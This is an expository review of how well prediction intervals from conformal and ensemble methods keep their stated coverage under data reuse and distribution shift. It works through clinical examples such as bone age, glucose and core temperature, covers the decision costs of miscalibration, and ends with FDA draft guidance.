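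Scaling has the same problem. When the scaling factor is estimated from 100 cases with normal errors, its sampling error alone makes the coverage of 90% intervals vary from about 84% to 94%.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calculates how many calibration cases are needed to keep coverage within a given tolerance. Keeping it within 2 percentage points of 90% with 95% probability takes roughly 860 cases. A hospital with only 100 can use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This raises the chance that coverage is at least 90% to about 98%, but it also raises average coverage to 95%, so most patients get wider intervals than they need. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows how to convert between a guarantee on average coverage and one on the probability of reaching a target coverage.

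Using more cases for calibration leaves fewer for training. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the resulting trade-off between accurate predictions and accurate coverage.

### When the calibration cases are not new

*Single-slice CT body-weight prediction with image and metadata fusion* (Carrion and Badawy, 2026) estimates patients' weight from one CT slice, for use in archives where weight wasn't recorded. The dataset had 34,336 slices from 17,965 patients. The best single network was off by 4.06 kg on average on a test set of 3,479 slices.

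They had set aside a validation set but later merged it with the training data for five-fold cross-validation. Each of the five networks trained on four-fifths of the data and predicted the remaining fifth. The network they chose had therefore trained on most of the validation patients. The table compares conformal intervals computed from its errors on those patients with intervals computed from its errors on the fifth of the data it had not trained on.

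| Source of the calibration errors | Test coverage, 90% intervals | Test coverage, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, mostly used in training | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| 6,171 slices left out of training | 89.0% | 93.8% |

Both rows used the same method and network. The 90% interval was ±8.00 kg with the left-out slices, but it must have been less than ±5 kg with the reused ones, because 69.5% of the test errors were within 5 kg. The validation patients did not differ from the test patients in age, sex or weight, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the mistake, and only a test on patients whose data had not been used before did.

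Even the better calibration errors came from data that had already been used for other decisions. Carrion and Badawy chose the network with the lowest error on its own left-out fifth of the data, 3.81 kg. They used the same fifth to decide when to stop training and to set the intervals. This selection favours errors that are small partly by luck, which may explain why coverage was slightly below target at both levels. Laves and colleagues also computed their factors on the images they had used to decide when to stop training, so those factors may be slightly too low.

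Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, analyse a related problem that arises when a developer searches many interval models for the narrowest one that covers 90% of the available cases. The selected model often reaches 90% partly by chance, so it can easily cover less than 90% of new cases. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore require somewhat higher coverage during the search.

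### One score per patient

Scans of the same patient tend to have similar errors, so they are not exchangeable with a scan of a new patient. Kong had 27 calibration lesions from 19 patients and kept only the highest score from each patient. If the patients are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to these 19 scores. The guarantee is also stronger, because an interval rule that covers a patient's worst lesion covers all the others too.

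With 19 patients, k is 16 at the 80% level, 18 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so the 95% intervals depend entirely on the patient with the largest score. With 18 patients, k would exceed the number of scores at the 95% level, and the guarantee would not hold for any finite interval. Even with 19, the 95% intervals could cover all lesions in anywhere from about 82% to 99.9% of new patients, depending on which patients were in the calibration set.

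Kong applied the correction to four methods that forecast the change in the logarithm of a lesion's volume. One was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar cases. The table shows what share of the 38 test lesions the 95% intervals covered.

| Method | Coverage before | Width before | Coverage after | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 94.7% | 2.45 | 94.7% | 2.60 |
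| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 2.88 | 100% | 3.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.7% | 2.30 | 100% | 2.79 |
| One standard deviation for all lesions | 99.7% | 2.44 | 100% | 3.08 |

Three of the four methods already covered nearly all lesions, but the correction made their intervals 14% to 26% wider. A conformal correction can narrow intervals, but this one was unlikely to because it used the largest of 19 scores. The widths are on a logarithmic scale, so the intervals are larger than they appear. For an average dropout interval after correction, the upper limit of the lesion's volume is about 27 times the lower limit. At the 80% level, where the correction did not depend on a single patient, the dropout intervals were 1.93 wide, a ratio of about 7 between the limits, and still covered 95% of the lesions.

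## What happens to coverage when the data change

All the corrections above set interval widths from errors on calibration cases, so they work only if later errors are about the same size. Suppose a hospital calibrates a bone-age network on its own X-rays, where the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.5 months. The 90% intervals then extend 9.0 months on each side of the prediction. A second hospital has a different X-ray machine, and the network's errors there have a standard deviation of 8 months. The same intervals cover only 74% of its children, and 90% coverage would require ±13.2 months. More calibration cases from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the 9.0-month estimate more precise.

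When a test pools data from two hospitals, overcoverage at one can hide undercoverage at the other. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats coverage within each hospital as a separate target.

### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. In the mildest form, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. In the earlier drug-dose example, intervals of ±12.8 mg covered nearly all the easy patients and 80% of the hard ones. If hard patients make up 80% of a new hospital's patients instead of half, coverage falls from 90% to 84%. The intervals that covered 90% of each group would still cover 90% overall, whatever the mix. Covariate shift therefore lowers coverage only if conditional coverage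 was already wrong for some patients, but no method can guarantee correct conditional coverage for every patient.

The range of outcomes can also change. A network trained on children aged 5 to 15 has to extrapolate when given data from a toddler, and its calibration errors do not measure how well it does so.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change. If the doctors at another hospital use a different atlas, they may assign a different bone age to the same X-ray. The images look just like the old ones, so checking them would not reveal the change.

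Real data tend to change in several ways at once. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists scanner field strength, manufacturers' scanning sequences and patient demographics as differences between brain-imaging centres. Hospitals can also differ in how many patients lack a blood test and in how large the prediction errors are for those patients.

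### Twelve image datasets

The 2023 benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues has eight regression datasets, plus four variants of the two synthetic ones. The earlier benchmarks they cite had only one or two. They trained the same type of network on 6,592 to 20,614 small images per dataset, used ten methods to produce intervals, and adjusted all the intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation cases. The table shows test coverage for three of the five methods that always give an answer: a fixed-width conformal interval, an ensemble of five point predictors, and a "Gaussian" ensemble whose five members each output a mean and a variance.

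| Predicted number | Change between validation and test | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a synthetic image | None | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Same (Cells-Tails) | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| Same (Cells-Gap) | Counts of 50–150 appear only in the test | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Angle of a chair | None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Same (ChairAngle-Tails) | From 15–75° to 0–90° | 62% | 61% | 62% |
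| Same (ChairAngle-Gap) | Angles of 30–60° appear only in the test | 66% | 75% | 73% |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Volume of the left heart chamber | From contracted to filled hearts | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other patients | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | From Austria to Australia | 71% | 74% | 82% |
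| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Other hospitals and staining | 84% | 81% | 55% |
| Area of buildings, from aerial images | From American cities to rural Austria | 64% | 77% | 81% |

Coverage was close to 90% for all five methods without a shift, but no method reached 90% on any dataset when the data shifted. Results were similar at nominal levels of 80% and 95%. Coverage fell step by step as the researchers widened the gap between the training and test ranges.

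The five methods' overall coverage on Cells-Tails, between 50% and 59%, overstates how well their intervals work outside the training range. If the test counts are spread evenly, about half the images show a number of cells inside that range. If the intervals still covered 90% of those images, they account for 45 percentage points of the overall coverage. The methods would then have covered only about 10% to 27% of the images outside the range.

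The heart-volume test is probably harsher than real hospital conditions, since a sensible developer would train on both contracted and filled hearts. The skin and tissue datasets are more realistic. On the tissue images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals were 12% wider than the conformal ones on validation data, yet covered far fewer test cases. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this.

### Two verdicts on ensembles

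Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, judged ensembles much more harshly than Gustafsson and colleagues, who found that ensembles did best overall on the real-world datasets. The paper is about coverage under shift, but its regression experiments use nine ordinary datasets with no shift. Even so, the ensemble's nominal 95% intervals covered only 39% to 92% of outcomes, depending on the dataset, according to the tables in the 2020 preprint. The average was 63%. A Gaussian process covered 89% to 99.9%.

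The ensemble did badly because Kompa and colleagues took its intervals from the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of 40 point predictions, which leaves out the noise in the outcome. On the power plant data, for example, the ensemble's intervals were about a quarter as wide as those of the Gaussian process and covered 40% of outcomes, compared with 96% for the Gaussian process.

Gustafsson and colleagues' plain ensemble also leaves out the noise, but their adjustment on validation data widened every interval by a constant, which roughly made up for the omission. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Once corrected, an ensemble of point predictors loses coverage under shift, as the other methods do. Averaged over the six real-world datasets in the table, coverage was 80% for the plain ensemble, 79% for the Gaussian ensemble and about 76% for the other three methods, so the advantage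 of ensembles is small.

*Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) estimated blood pressure from optical pulse signals and tested the models on external datasets. Ensembles generally gave the most robust predictions, but models trained with the Gaussian likelihood often gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates, particularly after recalibration. The study measured reliability with the interval score, which depends on interval width and accuracy as well as coverage, so the results don't show which method keeps its coverage best.

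### How intervals fail outside the training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods, all with 95% intervals, on seven engineering datasets. In the severe version of the test, five datasets required extrapolation, for example to older concrete, hotter days at a power plant or faster boats. In the other two, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed: a jet engine developed a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stayed in use through the winter.

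Without a shift in the data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under severe shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. Coverage was lower under extrapolation (46% on average) than when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed (81%). When the shift was milder and the old and new inputs still overlapped, average coverage fell much less, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was another 5 to 10 percentage points lower.

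The methods failed in different ways. Models based on decision trees predict a constant when an input goes outside the range of the training data. For buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, two of these models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned for the most glazed training buildings. The actual average was 25.4 kWh/m². Intervals from tree-based models contained the actual heating load for 2% to 4% of these buildings, with or without a conformal correction.

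Intervals based on the disagreement between an ensemble's members can be narrower where the errors are larger. *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction* used the disagreement between 300 trees to estimate the uncertainty in predictions of the temperature at which a plastic softens. For plastics with higher softening temperatures than those in the training data, the average error was 95.7 K, the average spread of the trees' predictions was 37.5 K, and coverage was 24%. For unfamiliar chemical classes, the average error was 47.0 K, the average spread was 66.0 K, and coverage was 93%.

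A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the training data, but the amount depends on its settings. In one of Lawal and colleagues' tests, it covered every outcome with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Deep ensembles came closer to being useful, because their wider intervals tended to go with larger errors (the median rank correlation was 0.65), but their intervals were too narrow overall and covered 60% of outcomes. Multiplying the widths by a larger factor could fix that, but computing the factor requires outcomes from the new conditions. Tuning a model on the old data doesn't replace those outcomes, since improvements on validation data had almost no correlation with improvements under severe shift (0.04).

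### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is selective prediction, in which the model makes no prediction for inputs that differ too much from the training data. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the network's internal representation of the training images. Their model made no prediction for a test image if its density under this mixture was lower than that of 95% of the validation images. The table shows the effect on a single network that outputs a mean and a variance.

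| Dataset | Coverage when answering everything | Share answered | Coverage of answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 66% | 90% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| Buildings | 70% | 65% | 77% |

Refusing to predict on unfamiliar images worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. The method answered for a share of images close to the share inside the training range, so it apparently detected which ones were outside. On heart volume, it refused 29% of the images and coverage barely improved. The method assumes that images on which the intervals fail also look unfamiliar, which was often false on real data. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what is familiar.

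Refusing to predict the cases on which an ensemble's members disagree most can lower coverage on the remaining cases. For the Gaussian ensemble on heart volume, coverage fell from 80% to 76%. Disagreement widens the intervals, so the refused cases may have been the ones whose intervals were wide enough.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If a new hospital has the same kinds of patients in different proportions, one can keep the old calibration cases and count some of them more heavily. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x at the new hospital divided by its frequency among the calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives the error of calibration case i the weight

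w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

where x is the new case, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out. The new case gets the weight w(x) divided by the same sum. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. A 90% interval extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

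In the dose example, where the share of hard patients rises from 50% to 80%, the weight w is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for hard patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for easy ones. With many calibration cases, the intervals widen from ±12.8 to ±15.3 mg and coverage returns to 90%.

The guarantee requires that the relation between inputs and outcomes stay the same and that every kind of input at the new hospital also occur among the calibration cases, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states. It also requires the correct weights, which users usually have to estimate from a batch of new inputs. Users can see some of the method's limits in the width of its intervals. With 100 calibration cases of average weight 1, a patient of a kind more than about 11 times as common at the new hospital as among the calibration cases carries over 10% of the total weight, so the 90% interval is infinitely wide and gives no information about the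 outcome.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested reweighting on simulated data in which noise grows with the input and new inputs came more often from the noisy end. The target was a miss rate of 10%. Two methods that ignored the shift missed 13.3% and 14.4% of outcomes on average, while a reweighted one missed 9.5%. The 9.5% is an average over 10,000 simulated calibration sets, and in 43% of those sets the reweighted intervals missed more than 10% of outcomes. A more cautious variant reduced that share to 5%, but its intervals were 22% wider.

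In Lawal and colleagues' tests on six datasets, reweighting under mild shift raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and worst-subgroup coverage from 83% to 92%, but the method abstained on 26% of cases. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not reduce the abstentions, which came from having too few calibration cases similar to the new ones. Under severe shift the method abstained on 85% of cases, and on the concrete dataset its intervals covered only 67% of the remaining cases, about eight per run.

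A change in the relation between inputs and target is harder to handle, because the weights depend only on the inputs. For the air-quality sensor, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, but cold and ageing had changed what the readings meant. The reweighted method gave intervals for 32% of the winter hours and covered 95% of those, a good result but not one guaranteed by any theorem.

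Reweighting has had mixed results on medical data. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) applied it to two breast cancer cohorts and reported average coverage of 93.3% on one of them. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* sorted pancreatic tumours into two types. With a 95% target, its coverage on another cohort was 84.7% both with and without reweighting.

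### Updating widths as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are available, the widths can respond to actual misses, whatever caused them. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the interval for case t uses the calibration error at level 1 − αₜ. For a 90% target, the rule after each outcome is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next interval wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower. The two balance when one outcome in ten is a miss.

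At the second hospital in the bone-age example, coverage starts at 74%. With γ = 0.01, it would rise to about 86% after roughly 80 outcomes. With a larger γ, the intervals adjust faster but their widths vary more.

Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. This is only an average over time, so coverage could still be 99% in summer and 81% in winter, or misses could persist in one group of patients. The rule also needs outcomes for a representative sample of cases. If doctors carefully re-read only the X-rays they find doubtful, the updates will reflect only those children.

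Lawal and colleagues did not test such updates, but their sensor looks like a suitable case. From December to March, monthly coverage of the 95% intervals was between 77% and 84% for the deep ensemble and between 69% and 74% for the Gaussian process. Coverage dropped with the season and stayed low, so there was time to correct it. How many outcomes a correction would need is still unknown.

### Recalibrating on local data

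A hospital can also collect its own calibration set and recompute the widths. The ordinary conformal guarantee then applies again if the hospital's future patients are exchangeable with those in the set. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends recalibrating for each new setting. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated its classifier on 1,000 images from an external dataset and tested it on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% at the 90% level and 94.6% at the 95% level.

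This is probably the safest remedy when a hospital can afford the labels, because it works for any kind of change that has already happened. It doesn't improve the predictions, so the second hospital in the bone-age example would get intervals 45% wider than the first. A small local calibration set would also leave their actual coverage uncertain. The network must also not have been trained on the local cases. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration measurements from engines that were also in the training data, coverage of new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, even without a shift.

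### Monitoring coverage in use

None of these remedies starts by itself, so someone has to notice that coverage has dropped. Interval width is not a dependable warning. Kompa and colleagues suggest it as a rough indicator of shift, based on their work with image classifiers. But in *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel strength prediction, coverage of nominal 90% intervals ranged from 37.6% to 91.0% depending on which data the researchers held out, while the average width stayed between 357 and 412 MPa. Coverage was lowest for steel from a data source absent from training.

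Counting misses is more direct. A hospital could check every 50 outcomes and investigate if 10 or more fall outside their 90% intervals. With correct coverage, this would raise a false alarm about once in 40 checks. If coverage had dropped to 74%, the hospital would detect the drop in a single check 87% of the time, but it would detect a drop to 86% only 15% of the time. Detecting such moderate drops reliably takes several hundred outcomes.

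*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a failure that any such check would catch. Coverage for a set of kidney disease classifiers fell from 0.97 to as low as 0.22 on data from another source, against a target of 0.90. One classifier still gave a single definite answer for each patient, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. However, *SteelAgent* notes that coverage alone cannot identify the type of shift, which determines whether reweighting could work.

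### Do newer pretrained models hold up better?

Developers now often start from a large model pretrained on a broad collection of images and adapt it to their task. It is unclear whether this protects the coverage of regression intervals, because the evidence comes from classification. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from such models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. A further comparison suggested that the improvement came from the pretraining rather than the models' larger size.

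*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models on satellite and aerial images. Under simulated clouds and other disturbances, models pretrained on such images became more overconfident than models pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where all models received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 for both groups on clear images. Under heavy cloud, it was 0.44 for the specialized models and 0.25 for the general ones. Ensembles and a standard recalibration did not prevent this, and letting the models abstain when confidence was low did not help much. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still answered almost every case, with an average accuracy of 15%.

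The two studies are compatible, since pretraining can be better than no pretraining but still leave a model badly overconfident if it is the wrong kind. A regression network built on a pretrained model therefore still needs a coverage test at the new hospital, even if it is well calibrated on familiar images.

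## How a too-narrow interval distorts a decision

Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's blood glucose will be 90 mg/dL in an hour, with a standard deviation of 8, and the patient needs treatment if it falls below 70. This threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the forecast, so the stated risk is about 0.6% if errors are normally distributed. If the true standard deviation is 16, the threshold is only 1.25 standard deviations below the forecast and the risk is 10.6%, about 17 times the stated risk. The model's 90% intervals are then half as wide as they should be and cover 59% of outcomes.

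Whether this changes the decision depends on the costs. Let P be the benefit of treating someone who needs it and L the harm of treating someone who doesn't. At a risk of p, treatment is worthwhile on average if

p × P > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (L + P).

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) uses the term "therapeutic threshold" for the risk above which treatment is justified. If missing a case of low glucose is 19 times as harmful as a needless treatment, the threshold is 5%. A doctor who believes the model's forecast of 0.6% will not treat, although the true risk is 10.6%. Among 1,000 patients with this forecast, treating no one misses 106 cases, which is as harmful as about 2,000 needless treatments. Treating everyone would result in 894 needless treatments. According to the model's probabilities, treating no one would be only as harmful as 118 needless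 treatments.

For this forecast, the overconfidence changes the decision only if a missed case is between about 8 and 160 times as harmful as a needless treatment. Rothblum and Yona quote a numerical example for colorectal cancer in which the ratio is 89. If the ratio were 4, the risk threshold for treatment would be 20%, and not treating would be right at either risk.

Overconfidence can also lead to too much treatment. Harris and colleagues' 2026 guide to uncertainty in pulse signals describes a clinician who starts a drug only when an interval around a measurement lies entirely above a limit. If the lower end of a 95% interval just touches the limit, the chance that the patient doesn't need the drug is 2.5%, assuming that misses are equally likely on both sides. If the interval's actual coverage is only 80%, that chance is 10%.

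### Errors near the threshold

If the model states a standard deviation of 8 mg/dL, a 5% risk threshold means treating everyone with a forecast below 83 mg/dL. With the correct standard deviation of 16, the cutoff is 96. The overconfident model therefore wrongly withholds treatment only when the forecast is between 83 and 96. At a forecast of 72, the stated risk is 40% and the true risk is 45%, so treatment is right either way. At 150, both risks are negligible. Coverage is 59% in all of these cases.

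Suppose the standard deviations are correct for everyone except the patients with forecasts between 83 and 96, a tenth of the total. Overall coverage rises to 87%, which would pass most tests on 200 patients, but the model causes the same wrong decisions as before. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise warns that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold. In its data, poor calibration in some cohorts reduced the benefit of using a model but hardly affected the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. A comparison of two such models could therefore miss the problem.

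Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, studied whether a decision maker can use a model's probabilities to predict the cost of a rule before adopting it. One of their examples is a hospital that schedules a new patient whenever a current one will probably leave within a few days. Incorrect forecasts lead to empty beds or overbooking. They prove that the predicted cost is correct for every rule of this kind only if the forecasts are calibrated separately among the cases on each side of the decision:

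P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α) = c for all c, y₀ and α.

Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, y₀ is the cutoff for the outcome and α is the risk at which the decision changes. In the glucose example, F(70) is the predicted risk, and patients with F(70) ≤ 0.05 go untreated. Calibration averaged over all patients is not enough, because errors among treated and untreated patients can cancel out.

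The method for achieving this stricter calibration finds the split with the worst calibration, corrects the forecasts on each side, and repeats. In a test with 2,500 simulated decision makers, who differed in their cutoffs and costs, it brought predicted costs closer to actual costs than the alternatives did, while ordinary recalibration did not consistently help. But for a network that outputs normal distributions, actual costs stayed about the same with or without recalibration, presumably because few cases were close enough to the threshold for the correction to change the decision. The simulation also never made one type of error more than 19 times as costly as the other.

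*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures the miscalibration of predictions about yes-or-no outcomes by the payoff that decision makers lose when they trust those predictions as they stand.

### Is underconfidence the safer fault?

Saeed and Aldera defended their kidney forecaster's wide intervals by arguing that underconfidence is much better than overconfidence in clinical use. The glucose example shows when this is true. Suppose 1,000 patients have forecasts spread evenly from 70 to 170 mg/dL, and the errors have a standard deviation of 16 mg/dL. The table shows the extra loss from stating half or double that standard deviation instead of the correct value, where one needless treatment counts as a loss of 1.

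| Cost of a missed case | Treatment threshold | Extra cost, standard deviation of 8 | Extra cost, standard deviation of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12 | 39 |
| 19 | 5% | 171 | 197 |
| 99 | 1% | 727 | 318 |

Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence only when a missed case is far worse than a needless treatment. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, overconfidence does more than twice as much harm. At 19 to 1 the two do about the same harm, and at 3 to 1 underconfidence does three times as much.

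Rothblum and Yona support a narrower version of this idea. They assume that the stated risks may be wrong by up to a known amount in either direction, and look for the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss. If one kind of mistake is sufficiently worse than the other, this threshold shifts to favor the less harmful one. With a therapeutic threshold of 5%, for example, it can make sense to treat someone with a stated risk of 4%. Using data on traumatic brain injury, they found realistic situations in which the more cautious threshold led to better decisions.

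That is an argument for adjusting the threshold, which each user can do according to how much harm each kind of error would cause. A developer who widens every interval imposes the same adjustment on everyone, including users for whom it goes in the wrong direction. In the example from Harris and colleagues, wider intervals would delay the drug for patients who need it. With warfarin, erring in either direction is unsafe, because a dose can be dangerously low or dangerously high.

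The harm from underconfidence is easy to count when forecasts trigger alarms. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) evaluates glucose forecasts by the alarms they would trigger. An alarm goes off if any forecast for the next 60 minutes falls below an adjustable cutoff, and at least an hour must pass before the next alarm. The main measure is the share of low-glucose episodes that get an alarm at least 15 minutes before they start. The evaluation also considers how many alarms patients would receive, so it measures the trade-off between catching episodes and limiting alarms, which coverage leaves out. Developers could also use it to choose a cutoff from past episodes without relying on stated uncertainties, although one cutoff for everyone would ignore that some patients are harder to predict than others.

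### Core temperature in the heat

People who work in extreme heat, such as firefighters and miners, can suffer heat stroke if their core body temperature rises too high. The most accurate thermometers are invasive, so researchers try to estimate core temperature from wearable sensors. In *Degrees of uncertainty*, Strickland, Ghisoni and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do this from the last 30 minutes of heart rate and skin temperature, and from information about the person, their clothing and their surroundings. They used about 140,000 measurements from 251 people, and no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes wearable monitors.

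The network's intervals are conformal. Strickland and colleagues divided the calibration cases into 24 groups by predicted temperature and set a separate width for each group, because errors were larger at high temperatures. They compared the network with ECTemp, a widely used algorithm that estimates core temperature from heart rate alone. They wrote their own version of ECTemp from published descriptions and took its uncertainty from the standard deviation it computes internally.

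| | Conformal network | ECTemp |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.29 °C | 0.34 °C |
| Coverage of 60% intervals | 63.76% | 2.45% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 94.75% | 14.78% |

Suppose a supervisor has to pull firefighters out of the heat when their body temperature reaches 38.5 °C, and both methods estimate one firefighter's temperature at 38.2 °C. If the errors are roughly normal, ECTemp's 90% interval extends only about 0.06 °C on each side, so the firefighter appears to be safely below the limit, but the actual chance of being above it is about 19%. With the network, the chance is still about 15%, but the interval extends a little over half a degree on each side and includes the limit, which gives the supervisor a reason to check.

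The two methods are almost equally accurate, so most of the difference in coverage comes from calibration. Nobody had adjusted ECTemp's standard deviations to match its errors on held-out people. Conformal intervals around ECTemp's estimates would also have about the right coverage for similar people, and would be only about a sixth wider than the network's. The comparison is therefore strong evidence for recalibration, but weak evidence for replacing ECTemp with a neural network.

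Strickland and colleagues also report a "12-fold improvement" in probabilistic accuracy. This is the ratio of the areas under the two coverage curves, 5,247 and 440. Perfect calibration would give an area of 5,000. Intervals wide enough to contain every outcome would give an area of 10,000 and count as a 23-fold improvement, so underconfidence can increase the ratio.

Their alert system lets users choose the level of the interval, and issues an alert when the interval crosses a temperature limit. The choice of level implies how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. At the 68% level, about 16% of temperatures lie above the upper end, so the system alerts the supervisor once the risk reaches 16%, which is the right threshold if a missed case is about five times as bad as a false alarm. At the 95% level, a missed case would have to be 39 times as bad. These figures are correct only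 if the intervals have the right coverage for the person wearing the sensor. For two racing drivers, intervals with nominal levels of 25% and 30% were enough to reach 68% coverage, so the standard 68% intervals were much too wide and would have caused unnecessary alerts.

Strickland and colleagues suggest recalibrating the intervals for each person. In their demonstration, however, they set the widths using the same test errors on which they then measured coverage, which guaranteed an improvement. They show the alerts for eight sessions but do not count the false alerts or the dangerous temperatures the system missed. The study therefore establishes a large difference in coverage, but the effect of that difference on safety has to be inferred.

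### Is a wrong interval worse than none?

Gustafsson and colleagues suggested that a model with overconfident uncertainty estimates may be less fit for safety-critical use than one that gives none. That depends on what people would do without an interval. Suppose 1,000 patients on a ward have glucose forecasts spread evenly from 70 to 110 mg/dL. The forecast errors again have a standard deviation of 16 mg/dL, and a missed case does as much harm as 19 needless treatments.

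| What the doctor relies on | Treats if the forecast is below | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast alone, as if it were exact | 70 mg/dL | 3,020 |
| The forecast with a standard deviation of 8 | 83 mg/dL | 1,080 |
| The forecast with the correct standard deviation of 16 | 96 mg/dL | 650 |
| The forecast and a rule of thumb to add 30 mg/dL to the limit | 100 mg/dL | 670 |
| Nothing; everyone gets treatment | – | 840 |

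A doctor who would otherwise take the forecast as exact is much better off with the overconfident interval. Taking a forecast as exact means assuming a standard deviation of zero, so even an interval that is far too narrow moves the decision in the right direction. But a doctor who already leaves a sensible safety margin, or treats everyone, would do worse by trusting the interval. Gustafsson and colleagues warn about this false sense of security, which arises only when the interval replaces caution people would otherwise have used. Only experiments with users can show how often that happens.

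*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives exact conditions for when a model is better than the two simplest policies. At a treatment threshold t, using the model is better than treating nobody if more than a fraction t of the patients it selects for treatment have the condition, and better than treating everybody if less than a fraction t of the remaining patients have it. On the ward, 6.8% of the patients with forecasts above 83 have low glucose. This is above the 5% threshold, so the doctor would do better to ignore the model and treat everyone.

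The same model, with the same 59% coverage, passes both tests if the forecasts range from 70 to 170 mg/dL, because only 2.1% of the untreated patients then have low glucose. Whether a given amount of overconfidence makes a model worse than useless therefore depends on the patients as well as the intervals. Hoessly's conditions are easy to check with only the stated risks, the outcomes and a threshold. With few patients, though, the observed rates can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

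A model that passes these tests can still be harmfully miscalibrated. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues note that some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" only if it makes a model worse than treating everybody or nobody. They argue that the definition should also include any case where recalibration would substantially improve decisions. With forecasts from 70 to 170 mg/dL, the overconfident model is better than both simple policies but leads to 171 more needless treatments per 1,000 patients than a calibrated one.

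### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published nonbinding draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit for approval. The FDA considers information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs important because it helps reviewers interpret those outputs. If no other rule specifies how to measure the uncertainty, the FDA suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which test how much the output varies when the same patient is measured again under the same or different conditions. It also recommends that developers explain any calibration of the model's output, report performance in important subgroups, and give confidence intervals for all performance estimates. The public summary should describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable.

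A developer could provide all of this without counting how often prediction intervals contain the true value. A bone-age network that gives the same wrong answer every time is repeatable. A confidence interval for its average error can be very narrow even if individual predictions are far off. The description of statistical confidence comes closest to a statement about coverage, but a developer could provide it by reporting only the nominal level. The FDA has put the guidance on its B-list, the lower-priority of its two lists of documents to finalize.

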